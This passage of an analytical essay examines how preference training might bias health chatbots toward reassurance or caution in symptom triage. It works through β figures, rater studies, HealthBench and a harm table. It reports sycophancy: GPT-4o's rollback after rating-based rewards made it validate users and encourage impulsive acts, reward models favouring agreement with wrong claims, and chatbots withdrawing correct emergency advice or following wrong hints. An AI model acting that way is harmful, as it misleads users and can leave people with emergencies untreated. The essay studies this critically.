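If β is 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of exp(4.05), or 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58. A chatbot that wrote the two replies equally often before training would now write the calm one about 98% of the time, although four in ten raters preferred the other.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same effect and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, if raters split 51 to 49 between two answers that a model gave equally often before training, the trained model would give the preferred one 98% of the time.

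The result also depends on how often the starting model wrote the calm reply. With β at 0.1, the formula gives these shares after training:

| Raters who prefer the calm reply | Calm reply at 50% before training | At 10% before | At 1% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 55% | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 60% | 98% | 86% | 37% |
| 70% | 99.98% | 99.8% | 98% |

A chatbot that already recommends going to hospital 99% of the time would still do so in most conversations after training on ratings that favor the calmer reply 60% of the time, but not if they favor it 70% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that if the starting model never writes a reply, the trained model won't either, whatever raters think of it.

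Slocum and colleagues mainly worry that training erases minority opinions, but they note that favouring the majority can be useful when raters disagree because some have made mistakes, since it removes some of the noise. In symptom advice, amplifying the majority's preference is harmful only if the majority is wrong. If 55% of raters correctly prefer the hospital reply, training raises the model's chance of giving that reply from 50% to 88%.

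Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then measured the gap between the two groups' average rewards. Agreement earned the higher average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the winner more likely to agree with the user where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely where it favoured correction. This supports the idea that a reward gap predicts whether a chatbot will shift toward agreement or correction, but the questions were mostly general knowledge, so the 30–40% may not hold for symptoms.

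The average gap between calm and hospital replies can wrongly predict the effect of strong training, as Shapira and colleagues also show. Suppose a chatbot writes the hospital reply half the time and one of ten calm replies the other half. Raters prefer each of nine calm replies to the hospital reply 60% of the time, but the tenth is so dismissive that they prefer the hospital reply 98% of the time. The calm replies then score slightly lower on average than the hospital reply, so very light training would make the chatbot marginally more cautious. With stronger training (β = 0.1), however, the chatbot drops the dismissive reply and writes one of the other nine about 98% of the time. So even if raters strongly dislike crude reassurance, training on their ratings may still lead a chatbot to give more polished reassurance.

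These calculations all assume ideal conditions. In practice, reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, training only approximates the best solution, and developers usually combine several kinds of reward. The calculations therefore predict the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

### A healthy rater and a worried patient

Researchers who study doctors' communication have long used stand-ins for patients. van Vliet, van der Wall and colleagues (2012), in *The Validity of Using Analogue Patients in Practitioner–Patient Communication Research*, reviewed 34 studies in which people watched videos of consultations and judged them, usually while imagining themselves as the patient. Most of these viewers were lay people or students without medical training, and their views largely overlapped with those of real patients. In a breast cancer experiment that compared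 a standard consultation with a more compassionate one, 123 survivors and 87 healthy women judged the doctor similarly.

The stand-ins were harsher, however, with ratings that averaged 54 on a scale from 0 to 100, while patients' satisfaction averaged 80 in a separate meta-analysis. This gap would matter little for preference data, which contain only comparisons between answers. Stand-ins may even be more useful for comparing answers, since patients who give nearly every doctor top marks reveal little about which one they prefer.

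A bigger concern is that the stand-ins in one study were students judging consultations with much older people, which may explain why their judgements were unrelated to the patients' own satisfaction. Age also matters for symptom advice, since a healthy 22-year-old may find "wait until morning" more sensible than a 70-year-old would.

The review also includes two studies in which stand-ins gave lower ratings to doctors or medical students who expressed more uncertainty. If lay raters treat chatbots the same way, they could mark down an honest reply that the headache is probably a migraine but might be a bleed. Training would then favour a more definite answer, whether it was to stay at home or to go to hospital.

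None of this directly tests urgency, because the review concerned how doctors communicate. People who feel calm also tend to underestimate how much fear would change what they want. A rater at a desk may not appreciate how badly the woman wants to hear that she will be fine, or to have someone examine her. The premise is therefore reasonable for tone but doubtful for urgency, where raters could prefer either more or less reassurance than a patient would.

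*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long spells of stressful work could change what raters prefer. Random changes in mood would mostly cancel out over many ratings, but a lasting shift in the same direction would not.

For example, suppose rested raters split evenly between the headache replies, while strained raters choose the calm one 70% of the time. If each group supplies half the ratings, raters choose the calm reply in 60% of comparisons, and the reward model learns the 0.405-point gap from the earlier example. Hiring ten times as many raters under the same conditions would only make the 60% estimate more precise. Checking agreement between raters might not reveal the bias, because the strained raters would share it.

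This remains a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data on actual raters, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from workers who label harmful content, not from people who compare chatbot answers. Strained raters might also prefer alarming answers to calm ones.

### Whether raters can spot bad advice

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the same chatbot answers to 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 each answered every post. Raters saw each post with all three answers in random order, without knowing which chatbot had written which. The physicians scored the three chatbots differently, including on whether the urgency was appropriate, while the lay participants rated all of them favourably.

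This fits the idea that lay raters miss faults that doctors notice, but the two groups answered different questions. Lay participants scored how easy each answer was to understand, how easy it was to act on and how trustworthy it seemed, but not whether its advice was urgent enough. A clear, practical answer can deserve high scores on all three and still tell the woman to go to bed. With only ten lay raters, the study also can't show how often lay people miss such faults.

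Larger studies suggest that lay people notice some bad advice. Shekar and colleagues found slightly lower ratings for inaccurate AI answers than for accurate ones, and most people in the survey by Denecke and Gabarron rejected the advice to ignore heartburn. The premise that raters cannot spot bad advice is too strong, but the arguments depend only on the weaker premise that, in some cases, raters miss the same error.

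If raters are usually right about chest pain, training will amplify their good judgement there. But training on a case that most raters misjudge, like either of the two vignettes that hardly any lay participants solved, could make a chatbot almost always wrong about that case, even if the same raters had improved its answers to most other questions. What the reward model learns from common complaints might correct some of these errors, or the errors might spread to other cases.

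### Who judges health answers

Companies can use physicians' standards, rather than lay ratings, to judge health advice. OpenAI developed HealthBench, a test of chatbots' health answers, with 262 physicians who had worked in 60 countries. It consists of 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and either a member of the public or a health professional. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the chatbot's answers, and emergency referrals are one of the test's seven themes, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*.

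HealthBench scores each answer against a set of criteria instead of comparing two answers. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, another model checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the total for the criteria it meets divided by the maximum possible. For the woman with the headache, a physician might write the criterion "tells the user to seek emergency care tonight". The calm reply would fail it, however pleasant it was to read. A kind tone would earn points only if a physician had written a criterion for it, and the reply would still fail the criterion on urgency.

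Even with good criteria, however, a model can give bad advice. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that the best models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but that their worst-case scores were a third lower and they still handled emergencies unreliably. A chatbot can raise its average score by explaining laboratory results well and still miss emergencies.

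HealthBench is a test, and a company can test a model without training it on the same judgements, but OpenAI seems to do both. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on answers over 600,000 times, and that their work had influenced "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". In an account of its products for health professionals, the company stated that physicians' feedback had directly informed model training.

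Physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 answers by June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). In one evaluation, physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5 Instant with answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access but without AI. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers less often missed warning signs or failed to refer people for care. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, but the evaluation does indicate that the company asks doctors, not only users, whether advice is urgent enough.

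Doctors also have preferences, such as wanting to avoid the regret of missing an emergency. Training on their feedback could therefore produce a cautious chatbot even if no lay rater preferred one.

Lay users can still influence the model through their conversations. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said it would not train its main models on conversations in that space. The exclusion in OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published in July, covers conversations that use connected medical records or Apple Health data. Other health conversations follow the user's ordinary training setting. Among people with access to the earlier version, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the dedicated space. Many symptom questions may therefore be available for training, though the announcement does not cover thumbs-up ratings on the answers.

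OpenAI has used such ratings before. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

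A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the chatbot's sycophancy. Internal tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the chatbot was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because of the users' response.

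OpenAI has used lay ratings to train a widely used chatbot, and they probably helped make it too agreeable. OpenAI also suspected the way the update handled memory and fresher data, so the ratings may not have been the main cause. The company did not report any effect on triage. An overly agreeable chatbot might confirm a worried user's fear that a headache is dangerous as readily as a calm user's belief that it is not.

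The episode also illustrates how sensitive a chatbot's behavior can be to the balance between different rewards. Suppose clinicians' criteria favor the hospital reply by 0.5 points, while users' ratings favor the calm reply by 0.405. The hospital reply then leads by about 0.095 points overall. With β at 0.1 and even starting odds, the chatbot would recommend hospital about 72% of the time. If developers halved the weight of the clinicians' criteria, that figure would fall to about 17%, even though neither group's judgments had changed. OpenAI has not published the weights it uses for health answers, and its accounts do not describe other companies' methods.

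### A thousand questions

The three arguments imply very different errors among real users. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about symptoms and 30 of them have an emergency. Ten of these emergencies look mild to a lay person. Of the 970 people without an emergency, 100 have symptoms that look alarming. Suppose training has pushed each preference to its limit, the chatbot can only advise staying home or seeking urgent care, and everyone follows the advice.

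A chatbot trained toward comfort tells everyone to stay home and misses all 30 emergencies. One trained toward caution sends everyone to urgent care, including 970 people who don't need to go. One that goes by how alarming the symptoms look sends 120 people, of whom 100 don't need to go, and misses ten emergencies. In the last two columns, a needless visit counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency as either 49 or 99.

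| What raters reward | Emergencies missed | Needless visits | Correct advice | Harm at 49 to 1 | Harm at 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 30 | 0 | 97% | 1,470 | 2,970 |
| Caution | 0 | 970 | 3% | 970 | 970 |
| Matching the lay guess | 10 | 100 | 89% | 590 | 1,090 |

The comforting chatbot gives correct advice 97% of the time, but it does the most harm of the three whether a missed emergency is 49 or 99 times as bad as a needless visit. The matching chatbot does the least harm at 49 times and the cautious chatbot does the least at 99, with the two equal at 87. The comforting chatbot does the least harm only if a missed emergency is less than five times as bad as a needless visit.

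The switch comes from the 880 people whose symptoms look mild. Ten of them have an emergency, a risk of about 1.1%, which is below the 2% threshold for urgent care at 49 to 1 but just above the 1% threshold at 99 to 1. People who disagree about which bias is worse may therefore agree on every medical fact and disagree only about how much weight to give a missed emergency.

The table doesn't show that the matching chatbot's advice changes nothing if users would have followed appearances anyway. Without it, the ten people with hidden emergencies would still have stayed at home, and the 100 with harmless but alarming symptoms would still have gone to hospital. The comforting chatbot is worse than no chatbot, because it also keeps at home 20 people who would otherwise have sought help. At 99 to 1, only the cautious chatbot improves on having no chatbot, with 970 units of harm instead of 1,090.

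In practice, a cautious chatbot would probably send only some people to hospital. It might tell the 880 people with mild-looking symptoms to see a doctor within a few days. This would cost much less than 880 emergency visits, but help could come too late for some of the ten with an emergency. Lay people are cautious in much the same way, so ratings that reward this caution could increase overtriage of mild cases without preventing undertriage of serious ones.

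### Other causes of the same errors

Chatbots could make these errors even without lay ratings. Some of the errors researchers have measured could come from too few extreme cases in the training data, a forced answer format, or facts that users leave out.

Another possible cause is that chatbots follow suggestions too readily. Afolabi and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 medical exam questions, first without a hint and then with one stating which option was correct. Without the hint, the chatbots answered 86–92% correctly. When the hint named a wrong option, ChatGPT chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Training on ratings may have contributed, but so may training to follow instructions, since the hint was worded as a fact and not as a patient's opinion. A chatbot can give the same bad advice whether it treats a user's guess as reliable information or has learned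 to please the user.

Developers may also cause the problem by trying to make a chatbot friendlier. Mittal and colleagues cite research in which training for warmth made models more likely to give in to users. Companies can train for warmth with example answers they write themselves, without collecting ratings. Mittal and colleagues' own health chatbots sometimes withdrew correct emergency advice, whether they were built on the medically trained MedGemma or on general-purpose models, so medical training did not remove the weakness.

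Information a chatbot stores about a user may also contribute. OpenAI reported that it sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a general effect. For example, a chatbot with a record of a user's years of migraines might dismiss a new headache that is unlike the earlier ones.

Raters' preferences between answers are unlikely to explain failures of ChatGPT Health's crisis-line banner, because the banner is separate from the text of the answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues extended their test of the banner to 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, with 16 versions of each. The banner appeared for only four of the vignettes, and it appeared more reliably when the person had not thought of a method than when they had.
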